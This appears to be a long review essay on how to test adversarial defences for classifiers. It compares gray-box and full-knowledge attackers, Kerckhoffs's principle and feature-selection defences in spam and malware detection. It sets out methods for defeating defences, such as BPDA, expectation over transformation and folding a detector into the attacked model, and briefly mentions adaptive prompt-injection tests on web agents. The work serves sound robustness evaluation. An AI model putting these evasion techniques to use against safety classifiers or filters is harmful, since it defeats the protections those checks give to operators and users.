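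Image quilting uses a library of one million patches, each five pixels square, cut from clean training images. The program replaces each patch of the incoming photograph with the most similar patch in the library, or with one picked at random from the ten most similar. It joins overlapping patches along the line where the seam shows least. The classifier receives only pixels from the library, so the attacker can influence the result only by changing which patches the program picks.

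Guo and colleagues attacked ResNet-50, a standard network that classifies 76% of unaltered photographs correctly. They used the fast gradient sign method, its iterative version, and two methods that search for small changes, DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack. Without a defence, the attacks nearly always succeeded. Transforming the images before the same network classified them raised accuracy under attack to 40–60% for cropping and 30–40% for total variance minimisation and quilting.

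The network had never seen quilted or smoothed images, which handicapped those two defences, so Guo and colleagues retrained it on transformed images. Quilting defended against 80–90% of the attacks when the attacker still had only the original network. When the attacker had the retrained network but not the transformation, the better defences classified at most about half of the attacked images correctly, and JPEG compression and bit-depth reduction did poorly.

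Much of the protection in the first test therefore came from keeping the retrained weights private. A company that secretly fine-tunes a public model is in the same position as the defender in that test. In a classifier-only test, the attacker has the deployed weights, so the test would understate the company's protection against people who have only the public version. The results also qualify the claim that an add-on needs no retraining, since these add-ons worked considerably less well without it.

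### A comparison on unequal terms

Guo and colleagues then compared their defences with ensemble adversarial training, which trains a network on adversarial examples built against several other networks. The adversarial changes to the images had an average Euclidean length of 6% of the image's own. The table gives the percentage of images classified correctly.

| Attack | Ensemble adversarial training | Quilting | Total variance minimisation | Cropping |
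|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.30 | 69.66 | 66.29 | 65.41 |
| Fast gradient sign | 69.15 | 39.55 | 31.37 | 49.52 |
| Repeated gradient sign | 5.07 | 33.22 | 40.99 | 43.89 |
| DeepFool | 1.84 | 34.54 | 44.69 | 44.92 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 22.23 | 30.51 | 48.41 | 41.06 |

A combination of cropping, total variance minimisation and quilting scored 51.51% against DeepFool, compared with 1.84% for ensemble adversarial training, but the attackers had different knowledge of the two defences. Ensemble adversarial training produces a single network with nothing in front of it, so an attacker who has the network has full knowledge of the system. The 51.51% was measured against an attacker who saw only the classifier.

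Guo and colleagues acknowledge that their defences have an advantage because they assume the attacker does not know the transformation. They write that their defences also have a disadvantage, because the rival method, ensemble adversarial training, used prior knowledge of the kind of attack and theirs did not. That helps to explain why the rival method does much better against the fast gradient sign method, which produced its training examples. The underlying networks also differed, as the accuracy on unaltered images shows.

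The comparison could have been made fair by giving the attacker the transformations, so that both scores described an attack on a complete system, or by withholding something from both attackers. Guo and colleagues could have done the latter by also testing the adversarially trained network on their adversarial images built against the original ResNet-50, but they report these transfer results only for their own defences. The test would have shown which defence better resists attacks made for a public model, which is the question the practical argument raises.

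The same difficulty affects Qin and colleagues' comparison with adversarial training, where the selector was clearly ahead only when the attacker did not know it. Any ranking that compares a defence with a hidden stage to a network the attacker can see in full may reflect the value of secrecy rather than the quality of the defence.

### The claim about attackers who know the transformation

Guo and colleagues also made a stronger argument for using transformations that are random and non-differentiable, meaning that they provide no usable gradient. They claimed that such transformations would be hard to attack even for someone who knew them. Quilting makes a discrete choice among patches, and total variance minimisation solves an optimisation problem around a random set of pixels, so an attacker cannot easily trace the effect of a pixel through either one. Because the output varies, the attacker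 also needs a change that works across many possible outputs. Guo and colleagues expected a median filter to be a weak defence because an attacker can compute gradients through it.

None of their experiments tested this claim, because no attacker in them had access to the transformation. This is easy to miss because the paper, when discussing the retrained networks, describes three of the transformations as fairly robust "in the white-box setting", although the experiment was gray-box by the paper's own definition. The paper leaves attacks designed to get around the transformations to future work. Athalye and colleagues later built such attacks and defeated the defences.

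That defeat refutes the stronger claim, but the gray-box measurements are still valid. Total variance minimisation and quilting did stop a good share of attacks designed without accounting for them.

### What a pass establishes

A classifier-only test measures resistance to particular attacks that are built using the classifier alone and kept within a stated budget. A low score is enough to show that a defence is weak, because an attacker with full knowledge of the system can run the same attack. JPEG compression and bit-depth reduction did badly enough in the gray-box test to be rejected as strong defences without a more elaborate attack. A high score does not establish how well the system would resist an attacker who also took into account the stage before the classifier.

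The standard objection to relying on the test is that passing it is necessary for robustness but not sufficient. The field's record supports this objection. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers spent much of the past decade on improvised defences that seemed effective because evaluation was not rigorous or standardised, and that later evaluations found most of them flawed.

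Someone who runs a spam filter could argue that they need to stop most of the attacks that arrive this month, not withstand every possible attacker, because they can change the filter if attackers adapt. A score from a test where the attacker sees only the classifier is relevant to that aim if the attacks in the test resemble the ones that arrive. To check this, the operator would have to examine the messages that got through as well as the ones the filter caught.

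## The case for treating the selector as part of the model

An operator who plans to change a filter once attackers adapt must notice when they do. CERIAS, a security research centre at Purdue University, points out that an attacker who works out a secret algorithm and tells no one can exploit it until someone fixes it. Many researchers therefore evaluate a defence as if the attacker already knew all of it except secret keys and fresh random draws. They treat everything else, including the selector, as part of the model under attack.

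Carlini and colleagues make this the guiding principle for threat models in general. They see "no justification" for studying an attacker who is unaware of the defence. In their view, stopping real attackers, finding a system's worst-case behaviour and comparing machines with people all require an estimate of the system's maximum vulnerability.

### Kerckhoffs's principle

The principle comes from cryptography. In *La cryptographie militaire* (1883), Auguste Kerckhoffs set out six requirements for military ciphers. The second is that the system must not depend on secrecy, so that it can fall into enemy hands without causing trouble. The third is that correspondents must be able to remember the key without written notes and change it whenever they like. By "secrecy" Kerckhoffs meant secrecy of the equipment, such as tables, code dictionaries and mechanical devices, not the key. An army has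 to give the equipment to many people, and any engagement one of them takes part in could compromise it.

Petitcolas (2023), in *Kerckhoffs’ Principle*, draws a more general rule from these two requirements. Any secret in a security system is a potential point of failure, so secrets should be few and easy to replace. A cipher key is easy to replace because the users can agree on a new one and keep using the same cipher. A leaked design can't be made secret again, and replacing it means building and distributing a new system.

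Schneier (2002), in *Secrecy, Security, and Obscurity*, argues that a design that must stay secret is part of the key, and that its owner should treat it that way. A selector makes a poor key because everyone who built or installed it knows something about it, and retraining may not change it much. Qin and colleagues trained two login selectors with different loss functions, and the two had identical attack scores for most users, which suggests that they often kept the same movements. In those cases, an attacker who knew what the first selector kept would also know what its replacement kept.

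Kerckhoffs also answered an argument much like the spam-filter operator's. Some experts held that a battlefield order has to stay secret for only three or four hours, so a cipher that takes that long to break is good enough, especially if its users can change the key. Kerckhoffs replied that many messages stay important for longer, and that an enemy who has broken one message can instantly read every later message in the same key. He considered the ability to change keys essential, but warned that an army could not count on changing them during a long campaign. An operator who relies on replacing a selector quickly faces the same difficulty.

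Guo and colleagues, whose image transformations did well against attackers unaware of them, also appeal to Kerckhoffs's principle. They object that defences such as adversarial training assume things about the attack, such as its distance measure or number of steps, so an attacker can get around them by changing the attack. On this reading, a defender must not rely on the attacker's choice of method. Carlini and colleagues take the principle to mean that a defender must not rely on the attacker's ignorance of the defence, which is closer to what Kerckhoffs wrote about equipment falling into enemy hands.

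The two readings are compatible. Guo and colleagues list effectiveness against an informed attacker among their aims, though they did not test it. The patch library in their quilting defence resembles the code dictionary, which Kerckhoffs specifically condemned. On the stricter reading, a tester must assume the attacker has a copy of the library.

### Ten detectors and three attackers

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, applied the principle to ten defences from seven papers. Most were detectors, which reject inputs they judge to be adversarial. An attacker has to fool the classifier and the detector with the same input. A detector does not alter the input as a selector does, but the tester still has to decide whether the attacker knows about it.

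They used three attackers. The zero-knowledge attacker builds adversarial examples against the unprotected classifier and does not know that a detector exists. The perfect-knowledge attacker has the detector and all its parameters. The limited-knowledge attacker knows the type of detector and how its designers trained it, but has neither the trained detector nor the exact training data. This attacker trains a substitute on other data, attacks the substitute, and relies on the same attack working against the real system.

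Running the tests in this order saves work. If the zero-knowledge attack succeeds, the detector has failed, because better-informed attackers can run the same attack. If the perfect-knowledge attack fails, the limited-knowledge attack should fail too, provided the perfect-knowledge attack was strong. The limited-knowledge test is therefore informative only when a detector stops the zero-knowledge attack but not the perfect-knowledge one. In that case, it shows whether hiding the parameters is enough to stop the attack.

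Kathrin Grosse and co-workers proposed a detector in 2017 that shows how much the results can differ. They add an "adversarial" class to the classifier's usual ones and retrain the network with attacked images in that class. Carlini and Wagner rebuilt this defence for MNIST, a set of small pictures of handwritten digits. They used their own attack, which searches for the smallest change that makes the network give a chosen wrong answer.

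When the attacks were built against the original network, the retrained network recognised 98.5% of them as adversarial and classified half of the rest correctly. The same attack succeeded every time when run directly on the retrained network. Since this attack doesn't limit the size of its changes to the input, the defence could still have helped by forcing larger ones, but their average Euclidean size rose only from 2.05 to 2.26, or about 10%.

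For the limited-knowledge test, Carlini and Wagner split the training data in half, trained one protected network on each half, and attacked one network using only the other. The attack succeeded 98% of the time with an average change of 5.3. That is much more than 2.26, but the same kind of transfer attack between two unprotected networks already needed 5.1. Nearly all of the extra difficulty came from hiding the classifier, since the detector increased the average change by only about 4%.

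### Joining the two parts

Grosse and co-workers' detector was easy to attack as a whole because it was already a single network. Zhitao Gong and co-workers had proposed a similar detector as a separate network, which caught 98% of zero-knowledge attacks. To attack it, Carlini and Wagner combined the two networks into one function. Let $Z_F(x)_i$ be the classifier's score for class $i$ out of $N$, before the network converts its scores into probabilities, and let $Z_D(x)$ be the detector's score, which is positive when it judges the input to be adversarial. The combined model has $N+1$ classes. For the original $N$ classes, $G$ keeps the classifier's scores unchanged. The extra class, "adversarial", gets a score that depends on both networks:

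$$G(x)_{N+1} = m(x) + m(x)\,Z_D(x), \qquad \text{where } m(x) = \max_i Z_F(x)_i.$$

Suppose the classifier's highest score is positive. If the detector's score is also positive, the last entry of $G$ is larger than the classifier's highest score, and $G$ outputs "adversarial". If the detector's score is negative, the last entry is smaller than the classifier's highest score, and $G$ outputs the classifier's answer. An input that $G$ assigns to the attacker's chosen class has therefore fooled both networks. The standard attack on $G$ succeeded every time, with an average change of 2.31.

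The exact form of $G$ matters because of how the attack works. It minimises

$$\lVert x'-x\rVert_2^2 + c\,\ell(x'),$$

where $\ell$ falls as the target class overtakes the others and $c$ sets the balance between a small change and a successful one. If $\ell$ varied by several orders of magnitude during the search, no single value of $c$ would work. Multiplying the detector's score by the classifier's highest score keeps the two on a similar scale.

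A stage in front of the classifier can be even easier to include. One of the ten defences blurs an image by replacing each pixel with the average of the three-by-three square around it. When attackers did not know about the blur, it corrected 80% of the attacks that had only just fooled the classifier. Averaging over small squares is the same operation as a convolutional layer, a standard component of image networks, so Carlini and Wagner treated the blur as a new first layer and attacked the longer network. The average change needed to fool it was no larger than for the network without the blur.

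The best technical argument for counting the selector as part of the model is probably the comparison with a network's first layer. Nobody would report a network's robustness against an attacker who was missing its first layer, yet calling that layer a "preprocessor" can make the same test look reasonable. The boundary between selector and classifier matters in practice when the classifier is public and the selector is private, but it then describes who has access to each part in that deployment rather than a property of the network.

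Another of the ten defences is close to a fixed feature selector. Arjun Bhagoji and co-workers describe each digit by its principal components, the directions along which the training images vary most, and pass only the first $K$ to the classifier. The version that was hardest to attack kept 25 components. Even an attacker with full knowledge had to change the image nearly three times as much as for the same type of network with all 784 components.

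So discarding features can protect a system even when the attacker knows exactly which ones it discards. The login selector also kept some of its advantage against an informed attacker. But Carlini and Wagner found that almost any ordinary, undefended convolutional network was harder to fool than the 25-component system, and that an ordinary network was also more accurate. When they put the same kind of reduction in front of a convolutional network, it added no robustness. A full-knowledge test measures how much protection remains, but a developer also has to compare the result with simpler alternatives.

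Of the ten defences, five gave no extra robustness against the perfect-knowledge attacker and three gave only slightly more. Carlini and colleagues later wrote that the 2017 study had included the zero-knowledge attacker only to show that some defences failed even against such a weak opponent. They regretted that the study had not made this clear, and asked other researchers not to cite it in support of zero-knowledge testing.

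### How a known selector enters the attack

An attacker who knows $s$ wants the gradient of the loss of the whole system. If $s$ is differentiable, the chain rule gives it:

$$\nabla_x L\big(f(s(x)),y\big) = J_s(x)^{\top}\,\nabla_z L\big(f(z),y\big)\Big|_{z=s(x)}$$

The right-hand factor is the gradient at the selector's output, which a classifier-only attacker could compute. Each entry of the matrix $J_s(x)$ is the rate at which one output of $s$ changes with one input. Multiplying the gradient by the transpose of this matrix converts a desired change in the classifier's input into a change in the original input.

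For a fixed mask, $J_s$ is a diagonal matrix with the mask's ones and zeros on the diagonal. The gradient is zero for every dropped feature, so the attacker spends the whole budget on features that reach the classifier. A mask that depends on the input has an extra term:

$$\frac{\partial s_i}{\partial x_j} = M_i(x)\,\mathbb{1}[i=j] + x_i\,\frac{\partial M_i(x)}{\partial x_j}$$

The first term is the direct effect of changing a kept feature, and the second is the effect of that change on the selection. When the selector makes a hard choice, $M_i$ jumps between 0 and 1, so its derivative is zero almost everywhere and does not exist at the jump. The attacker can still use the gradient to choose changes to the kept features, but not to find changes that would make the selector keep different ones.

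Athalye and colleagues use the term "obfuscated gradients" for defences that leave an attacker without useful gradients, and distinguish three causes. Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, often because of rounding or switching. Stochastic gradients vary with the defence's random draws. Exploding or vanishing gradients become too large or too small to use because the defence runs a long chain of computations. In all three cases, the adversarial examples may still exist and only be harder to find using gradients.

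#### Stages without a useful gradient

Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) deals with the first problem. In each step, the attacker runs the real defended system forwards, then substitutes a smooth function $g$ for $s$ when working backwards to the gradient. If $s$ cleans an image, its output is close to its input, so the attacker can use the identity function, $g(x)=x$. The approximation at the current image $\hat x$ is then

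$$\nabla_x f(s(x))\big|_{x=\hat x} \approx \nabla_x f(x)\big|_{x=s(\hat x)}.$$

The attacker cleans the current image, computes the classifier's gradient at the cleaned version and uses it to adjust the uncleaned image. These gradients are slightly wrong, so the attack often needs more steps, but they are useful on average. Athalye and colleagues found that the forward pass had to use the real cleaning stage. Using the substitute in both the forward and backward passes made the attack many times less effective against one defence and useless against another.

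The identity function would be a poor substitute for the login selector, which drops most of the movements. The attacker would get gradients for dropped movements and waste effort on changes that never reach the authenticator. The attacker would do better with a smooth version of the mask, such as the Gumbel-softmax approximation that Qin and colleagues used to train the selector.

#### Random stages

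If $s$ depends on a random draw $r$, the attacker looks for a change that works well on average. Expectation over transformation does this by using the fact that the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients:

$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_r\big[f(s_r(x))\big] = \mathbb{E}_r\big[\nabla_x f(s_r(x))\big] \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla_x f(s_{r_i}(x))$$

The attacker makes $n$ random draws on their own machine, computes a gradient for each and moves the input in the average direction. For a stage like total variance minimisation, which is random and hard to differentiate, the attacker combines this method with BPDA.

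Carlini and Wagner had used the same idea against a detector that runs the classifier many times, with random parts of it switched off, and rejects an input if the outputs vary too much. Their first attack used a combined function like $G$, and the detector still caught it 60% of the time. They then averaged the attack's loss over several random versions of the network and succeeded 98% of the time.

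The randomness still made attacks somewhat harder. The average change an attack needed rose from 2.05 to 3.68 on MNIST. On the colour images of CIFAR-10 it grew about fivefold, though people still could not see it. Carlini and Wagner considered this the only one of the ten defences they had not completely broken.

### The 2018 case study

Athalye and colleagues used these methods on defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. They examined all nine that claimed, without a mathematical proof, to withstand an attacker with full access. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. Their attacks defeated six of these completely and one partly.

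Several of the seven defences put a stage in front of the classifier. Thermometer encoding replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes six ones followed by four zeros. Another defence resizes each image by a random amount and places it at random on a blank background. PixelDefend uses a generative model, which has learned what normal images look like, to move each input towards a more probable image. The table compares the defences' originally reported accuracy under attack with their accuracy under the new attacks.

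| Stage in front of the classifier | Images | Accuracy in earlier tests | Accuracy under the new attack | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% | BPDA |
| Guo and colleagues' transformations | ImageNet | over 60% | 0% | BPDA and expectation over transformation |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% | expectation over transformation |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% | BPDA |

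The figures for the transformations are for the strongest one, under the smallest budget that Guo and colleagues considered. The random resizing defence shows why a defender's judgement of what is feasible may be unreliable. Its designers had dismissed an attack over many random layouts as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues carried one out by sampling layouts, and it reduced accuracy to zero even when an attack had to fool the system ten times out of ten to count as successful.

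The partial success was against Defense-GAN, which replaces an image with the closest one a generative model can produce. The attack worked on 45% of handwritten digits. Adversarial training was one of the two defences that did not rely on obfuscated gradients, and it kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when perturbations were limited to about 8/255. It has no separate stage to hide, because the protection lies in the classifier's weights.

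Weak tests can also lead to worse systems. The thermometer encoding paper combined the encoding with adversarial training, using an attack designed for the encoding, and reported 80% accuracy. BPDA reduced this to 30%, well below adversarial training on its own. The network had learned to resist an attack that was too weak, and adding the front stage had made the system less robust.

### Since 2018

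Two more input-cleaning defences, Pixel Deflection and a guided denoiser, soon failed in the same way. *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses* (2018) concluded that neither was robust. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that the share of defences whose authors tested them with adaptive attacks then rose, from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. The failures of 2017 and 2018 are therefore a poor guide to how often later papers left the front stage out of the attack.

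Tramèr and colleagues examined 13 newer defences and substantially reduced the reported accuracy of every one, even though almost all of them had come with adaptive tests. They advise testers to attack the full defence and to include preprocessing "if at all possible". By then, the main weakness in the tests was often poor attacks rather than an attacker who was assumed to know too little.

One of the 13 defences, *k*-winners-take-all, bears directly on selectors. It keeps only the largest outputs of each layer and sets the rest to zero. Its designers intended this hard selection inside the classifier to disrupt gradients, and they reported 13.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10 for an ordinary network and 50.0% for an adversarially trained one. Tramèr and colleagues averaged gradients over 20,000 randomly altered copies of the image at each step, which smoothed out the jumps caused by the selection,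 and accuracy fell to 0% and 0.16% respectively. A selector's hard choices are therefore not a reliable barrier on their own, though this result does not show how a selector of mouse movements would fare under a one-movement budget.

The same approach has spread to language models. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) concludes that a defence tested only on a fixed set of attacks should not be considered robust. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) compares an attacker who does not know the defence with one who knows its mechanism, prompts and decision rules. Even the second attacker lacks full knowledge, because they have no access to the defence's weights.

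### If the selector really is secret

The practical objection to full-knowledge testing is that it may test a system against an attack it will never face. If nobody outside the company learns what the selector does, a score that assumes attackers know it understates the protection. CERIAS accepts that secrecy provides some security, because it makes attackers do more work. Athalye and colleagues, citing a private exchange with Guo and colleagues, mention that quilting may be stronger against an attacker who lacks complete information about the process.

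The comparison with cryptography also has limits, because publishing a selector may remove much of its benefit, whereas publishing the design of a good cipher barely weakens its users' security. Schneier notes that cryptographers can put all the necessary secrets into a key, but designers of other systems cannot. Airline security depends on dozens of secrets, including cockpit door designs and screening procedures, with no obvious way to reduce them to one. A company with a learned selector may be in a similar position, and it would be unreasonable to tell it to publish everything merely because a cipher designer could.

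Schneier, however, distinguishes deciding to publish a design from deciding to depend on its secrecy. A company can keep its selector private and still report how the system performs if the selector leaks, which is all that full-knowledge testing requires. Carlini and colleagues also accept that a study's purpose affects its method, and that a test of one spam filter whose model attackers cannot reach will look very different from a test of a self-driving car's vision. But they still expect a defender who relies on a secret to justify that reliance.

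The justification for assuming that the selector is secret has to come from outside the robustness test. A tester who withholds the selector from the attacker has already assumed secrecy, so a high score cannot support that assumption. If a company advertised the two-movement login selector's score against an uninformed attacker, 34 percentage points of that score would depend on secrecy, and probably more, since the informed attack was not the strongest available.

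Relevant evidence would include who has had access to the selector, whether a copy runs on customers' devices, what an outsider could infer by submitting many inputs, and how quickly the company could deploy a replacement that makes different choices. Athalye and colleagues suggest that any convincing threat model should at least assume the attacker knows the system's architecture and training algorithm and can submit queries. Under that minimum, a company can treat the selector's trained weights as secret, but not the selector's existence or how it was trained. The usual classifier-only attacker knows neither of these, so a company that cites that test has to show more than that its weights are safe.

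## The case for reporting several levels of knowledge

An attacker may know how a company trained its selector but not have a copy of it, or may know which features the selector keeps but have no access to the classifier. Comparing only the classifier-only and full-knowledge attackers covers neither case. Some researchers therefore split an attacker's knowledge into parts and recommend testing a defence against several combinations of them.

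### The parts of an attacker's knowledge

In *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack*, first published in 2014, Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2017) ask testers to state an attacker's goal, knowledge and capability before running any attack. They divide knowledge into the training data, the features, the learning algorithm, the trained parameters and any feedback the attacker can get by submitting inputs.

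Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, give the first four parts a compact notation. With slightly different letters, complete knowledge is

$$\theta = (D, X, A, w),$$

where $D$ is the training data, $X$ the features, $A$ the learning algorithm and $w$ the trained parameters. A hat marks any part that the attacker has to replace with a substitute. The usual limited-knowledge attacker is $(\hat D, X, A, \hat w)$. This attacker knows the features and the type of classifier, collects similar data and trains a substitute classifier to attack. The zero-knowledge attacker has a hat on all four parts, and so knows far less than the attacker to whom Carlini and Wagner gave the same name, who has the whole classifier.

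Even an attacker who can only estimate the training data, features, learning algorithm and parameters needs some idea of the features. Biggio and Roli give the example of someone who adds code that never runs to a malicious program. If the detector examines only what the program does when it runs, the addition has no effect. Forging a mouse movement also has no effect if the login selector discards it.

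A selector does not fit neatly into the notation. If it always keeps the same features, $X$ could mean the features before or after selection, and a tester has to say which. If it chooses features separately for each input, it has its own algorithm, training data and parameters, so it needs a separate entry in the list.

When attacker knowledge is split into parts, two attackers may each know something the other does not. For example, the classifier-only attacker knows $w$ but not the selector, while a limited-knowledge attacker may know the selected features but not $w$. The argument that more knowledge cannot hurt the attacker applies only when one attacker knows everything the other knows, so a tester has to try both to find out which is more dangerous.

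### Performance against attack strength

Biggio and colleagues also recommend measuring performance at many attack strengths and plotting the results as a curve. Their spam-filter experiment shows why. They trained eight filters by combining two kinds of linear classifier with vocabularies of 1,000, 2,000, 10,000 and 20,000 words. Each filter adds up the weights of the words in an email and blocks it if the total is high enough.

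The simulated spammer knew every weight, which makes the best attack on a linear filter easy to compute. The spammer ranks the words by the size of their weights and works down the list, disguising words that count towards spam and inserting words that count against it, until it reaches the limit on changes. The eight filters performed almost equally well without an attack, but their performance fell at very different rates under attack, and all failed completely at between 30 and 50 changed words. The filter that used logistic regression and 20,000 words performed best at every attack strength.

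A tester can draw one such curve for each level of knowledge. The vertical distance between two curves is the gap in robust accuracy at a given budget. The horizontal distance is the number of extra changes that the less-informed attacker needs to get the same result, which may be more useful to someone running a spam filter.

However, the conclusion can depend on how the horizontal axis measures the attacker's changes. The spam result suggests that dropping features helps the attacker, because the classifier with the largest vocabulary did best. Bao, Muñoz-González and Lupu (2018), in *Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks through Embedded Feature Selection*, argue that comparing the total number of changes is unfair when classifiers use different numbers of features. When they measured changes relative to the number of features, they found that feature selection made linear classifiers harder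 to evade.

Suppose that evading a 100-word filter takes 5 changes and evading a 1,000-word filter takes 10. The larger filter is twice as hard to evade if we count total changes, but the smaller one is five times as hard if we count changes as a share of the vocabulary (5% against 1%). The total matters to a spammer who wants to alter as few words as possible. The share is more useful if a second program looks for unusual emails, and Bao and colleagues found that attacks stood out more from genuine inputs when there were fewer features.

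Knowledge may also matter less than capability. Biggio and colleagues tested a login system that combines a face match with a fingerprint match. The attacker knew whom to impersonate and which two traits the system checked, but not how it combined them. When the system was set to accept 90% of genuine users and 0.1% of ordinary impostors, a perfect copy of the face raised the impostor's chance of being accepted to 10%, and a perfect copy of the fingerprint raised it to about 70%. Assuming perfect copies is pessimistic, but the results show that an attacker with little knowledge can defeat a system by forging one trait well.

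### Selecting features with an attacker in mind

Zhang, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Feature Selection against Evasion Attacks*, a different team from the one behind the diffusion-model defence, designed a selection method that takes evasion into account. It looks for a mask $m$ that keeps a set number of features and maximises

$$G(m) + \lambda\, S(m).$$

Here $G$ is the classifier's accuracy on ordinary data, and $S$ is the smallest number of changes that gets a malicious sample past the classifier, averaged over malicious samples. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much accuracy the designer will give up to make evasion harder. The program adds or removes one feature at a time. For every candidate, it retrains the classifier and simulates attacks on it, which is slow.

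Zhang and colleagues considered a measure of security for linear classifiers that is easier to compute, based on how evenly a classifier spreads its weights over the features. Across 200 classifiers, this measure was almost uncorrelated with the measured effort needed to evade them.

They tested their method and ordinary feature selection against two attackers. The perfect-knowledge attacker has the real classifier. The limited-knowledge attacker trains a substitute on less data and attacks the substitute. Both use the whole budget to make the malicious sample look as legitimate as possible, because a sample that only just fools the substitute will often fail against the real classifier.

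The spam test started from 500 candidate words and allowed the attacker up to 20 changes per email. The real filter learned from 2,500 emails and the attacker's substitute from 500. Zhang and colleagues set each filter to block 1% of legitimate email and compared how much spam it caught. Without an attack, the two selection methods did not differ by a statistically significant amount. Under attack, filters using the new method caught significantly more spam against both attackers, at every limit on changes and for each of the four subset sizes plotted, from 100 to 400 words.

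The PDF test used counts of 114 keywords, and the attacker could add up to 50 keywords but not remove any. The new method again did better on average, but results varied much more from run to run. Against the limited-knowledge attacker, its advantage was statistically significant with 23, 46 or 68 features, except at budgets of about three keywords or fewer. Against the perfect-knowledge attacker, only a few comparisons were significant. The limited-knowledge results alone would have made the new method seem clearly better for PDF files.

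These tests don't measure the value of hiding a selector. Zhang and colleagues note that changing 20 words may be enough to evade the spam filter almost every time, even when the attacker has only a substitute classifier, "provided that the selected features are known to the attacker". Their limited-knowledge attacker knows the selected features but not the classifier, which is nearly the reverse of the classifier-only attacker. The result suggests that keeping the classifier private offers little protection against an attacker who can change 20 words.

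### Knowing the selection algorithm

In *Is Feature Selection Secure against Training Data Poisoning?*, Xiao, Biggio and colleagues (2015) list knowledge of the selection algorithm separately from knowledge of the training data and of the original features. They add that, in a very pessimistic case, the attacker might also discover which features were selected. This distinction is useful for any selector, because an attacker who knows the algorithm but runs it on other data may select different features.

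Their experiment tested poisoning, in which the attacker adds files to the training data, rather than evasion. They trained malware detectors on 300 PDF files, using the same kind of keyword counts. One method was LASSO, which fits a linear classifier while pushing many of its weights to exactly zero. The features with non-zero weights are the ones selected. When poisoned files made up 20% of the training set, LASSO's error rate rose from 2% to 20%.

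To see what happened to the selection itself, Xiao and colleagues compared the top $k$ features before and after poisoning. If the two lists share $r$ features out of $d$ in total, the stability index is

$$I = \frac{rd - k^2}{k(d-k)}.$$

The measure of similarity between two feature lists equals 1 when they are identical and 0 when they overlap only as much as two random lists would. With 114 features and lists of 30, random lists share about eight features on average. Less than 5% poisoning, or about 15 added files, was enough to make the features LASSO selected close to random.

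An attacker with a separate set of 300 files did about as well as one with the real training data, so keeping the data secret gave almost no protection. Both attackers knew the selection algorithm, so the experiment can't show how much protection hiding it would have given.

Xiao and colleagues conclude that attackers can "completely control" the selection, which goes further than their evidence. They designed their attack to maximise error, and it made the selection nearly random. They describe but do not test a different attack, which would make the selector keep a particular set of features. If that attack worked, an attacker could learn something about which features the selector keeps by influencing the choice, without seeing the result.

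### A malware detector in public use

PDFrate is an online service that estimates how likely a PDF file is to be malicious. In *Practical Evasion of a Learning-Based Classifier*, Šrndić and Laskov attacked it under scenarios that independently varied the attacker's knowledge of the features, the training data and the classifier. Rating each as high or low gives eight scenarios. "High" means enough knowledge to help the attacker substantially, but not necessarily complete knowledge. The developers of PDFrate had described 135 of its 202 features.

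The attacks inserted content that PDF readers ignore but PDFrate counts. This let the attacker set about one sixth of the features freely and increase another sixth. On 100 malicious files, an attacker who knew only about the features lowered PDFrate's scores from almost 100% to a median of about 33%. An attacker who also knew the type of classifier and had the training data lowered the median to about 28%. Most of the drop therefore didn't depend on knowing the classifier type or having the training data, so an operator would have gained little by paying to keep them secret.

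Šrndić and Laskov tested only the four scenarios in which the attacker knows the features well. They knew of no technique for the other four, in which the attacker would have to infer the features from the detector's outputs. The untested scenarios most resemble an attack on a system with a hidden selector, so the study can't show how much such a selector would have helped.

### Secrecy and hardening

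In *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?*, Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018) propose a similar scheme with four dimensions: features, algorithms, instances (the training examples) and leverage (the features the attacker can change). Because it includes leverage, the scheme covers limits on what the attacker can do as well as on what they know, so a tester must consider separately whether the attacker can see a feature and whether they can change it.

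Suciu and colleagues observe that security companies tend to hide features rather than algorithms, for example by adding undisclosed features to a malware detector. Research on transfer, however, had mostly varied what the attacker knew about the algorithm. When the researchers also limited an existing evasion attack along the other dimensions, it transferred less well than earlier tests had suggested. This supports the practical argument that testing with a well-informed attacker can overstate the danger to a system with secret features.

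For each dimension, they also ask whether a defence relies on secrecy or on hardening, which limits what an attacker can achieve. They classify feature squeezing, which reduces the detail in an image, as feature secrecy because it assumes the attacker does not know about the reduction.

A selector can protect a classifier both by hiding which features count and by leaving the attacker fewer features worth changing. In the login study, about half of the selector's benefit disappeared when the attacker knew the selector. Testing at only one level of knowledge could not have separated the two effects.

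### The translucent-box test

*Random Spiking and Systematic Evaluation of Defenses Against Adversarial Examples* (Ge, Chau and colleagues, 2020) recommends testing every defence at two levels of attacker knowledge. In the usual white-box test, the attacker has full knowledge. In the other, called translucent-box, the attacker knows the defence, the network's architecture, the training algorithm and the distribution of the training data, but not the trained parameters. The translucent-box test resembles Carlini and Wagner's limited-knowledge test.

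This attacker can repeat the training process, including the defence, to produce substitute systems. If attacks developed on the substitutes fail against the real system, the protection must come from differences between training runs. Comparing this attacker's results with the white-box score therefore measures fairly directly how much protection comes from keeping the trained weights private.

The result depends on how hard the attacker tries. In a common test, the attacker builds each attack against one substitute and checks whether it works on the target. Ge and colleagues instead searched for changes that fooled eight substitutes at once. They then tried each altered image on seven further substitutes and kept it only if it fooled at least five of them. For the same size of change, these images fooled the target significantly more often than images built against one substitute. A test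 with one substitute can therefore overstate how much protection private weights give.

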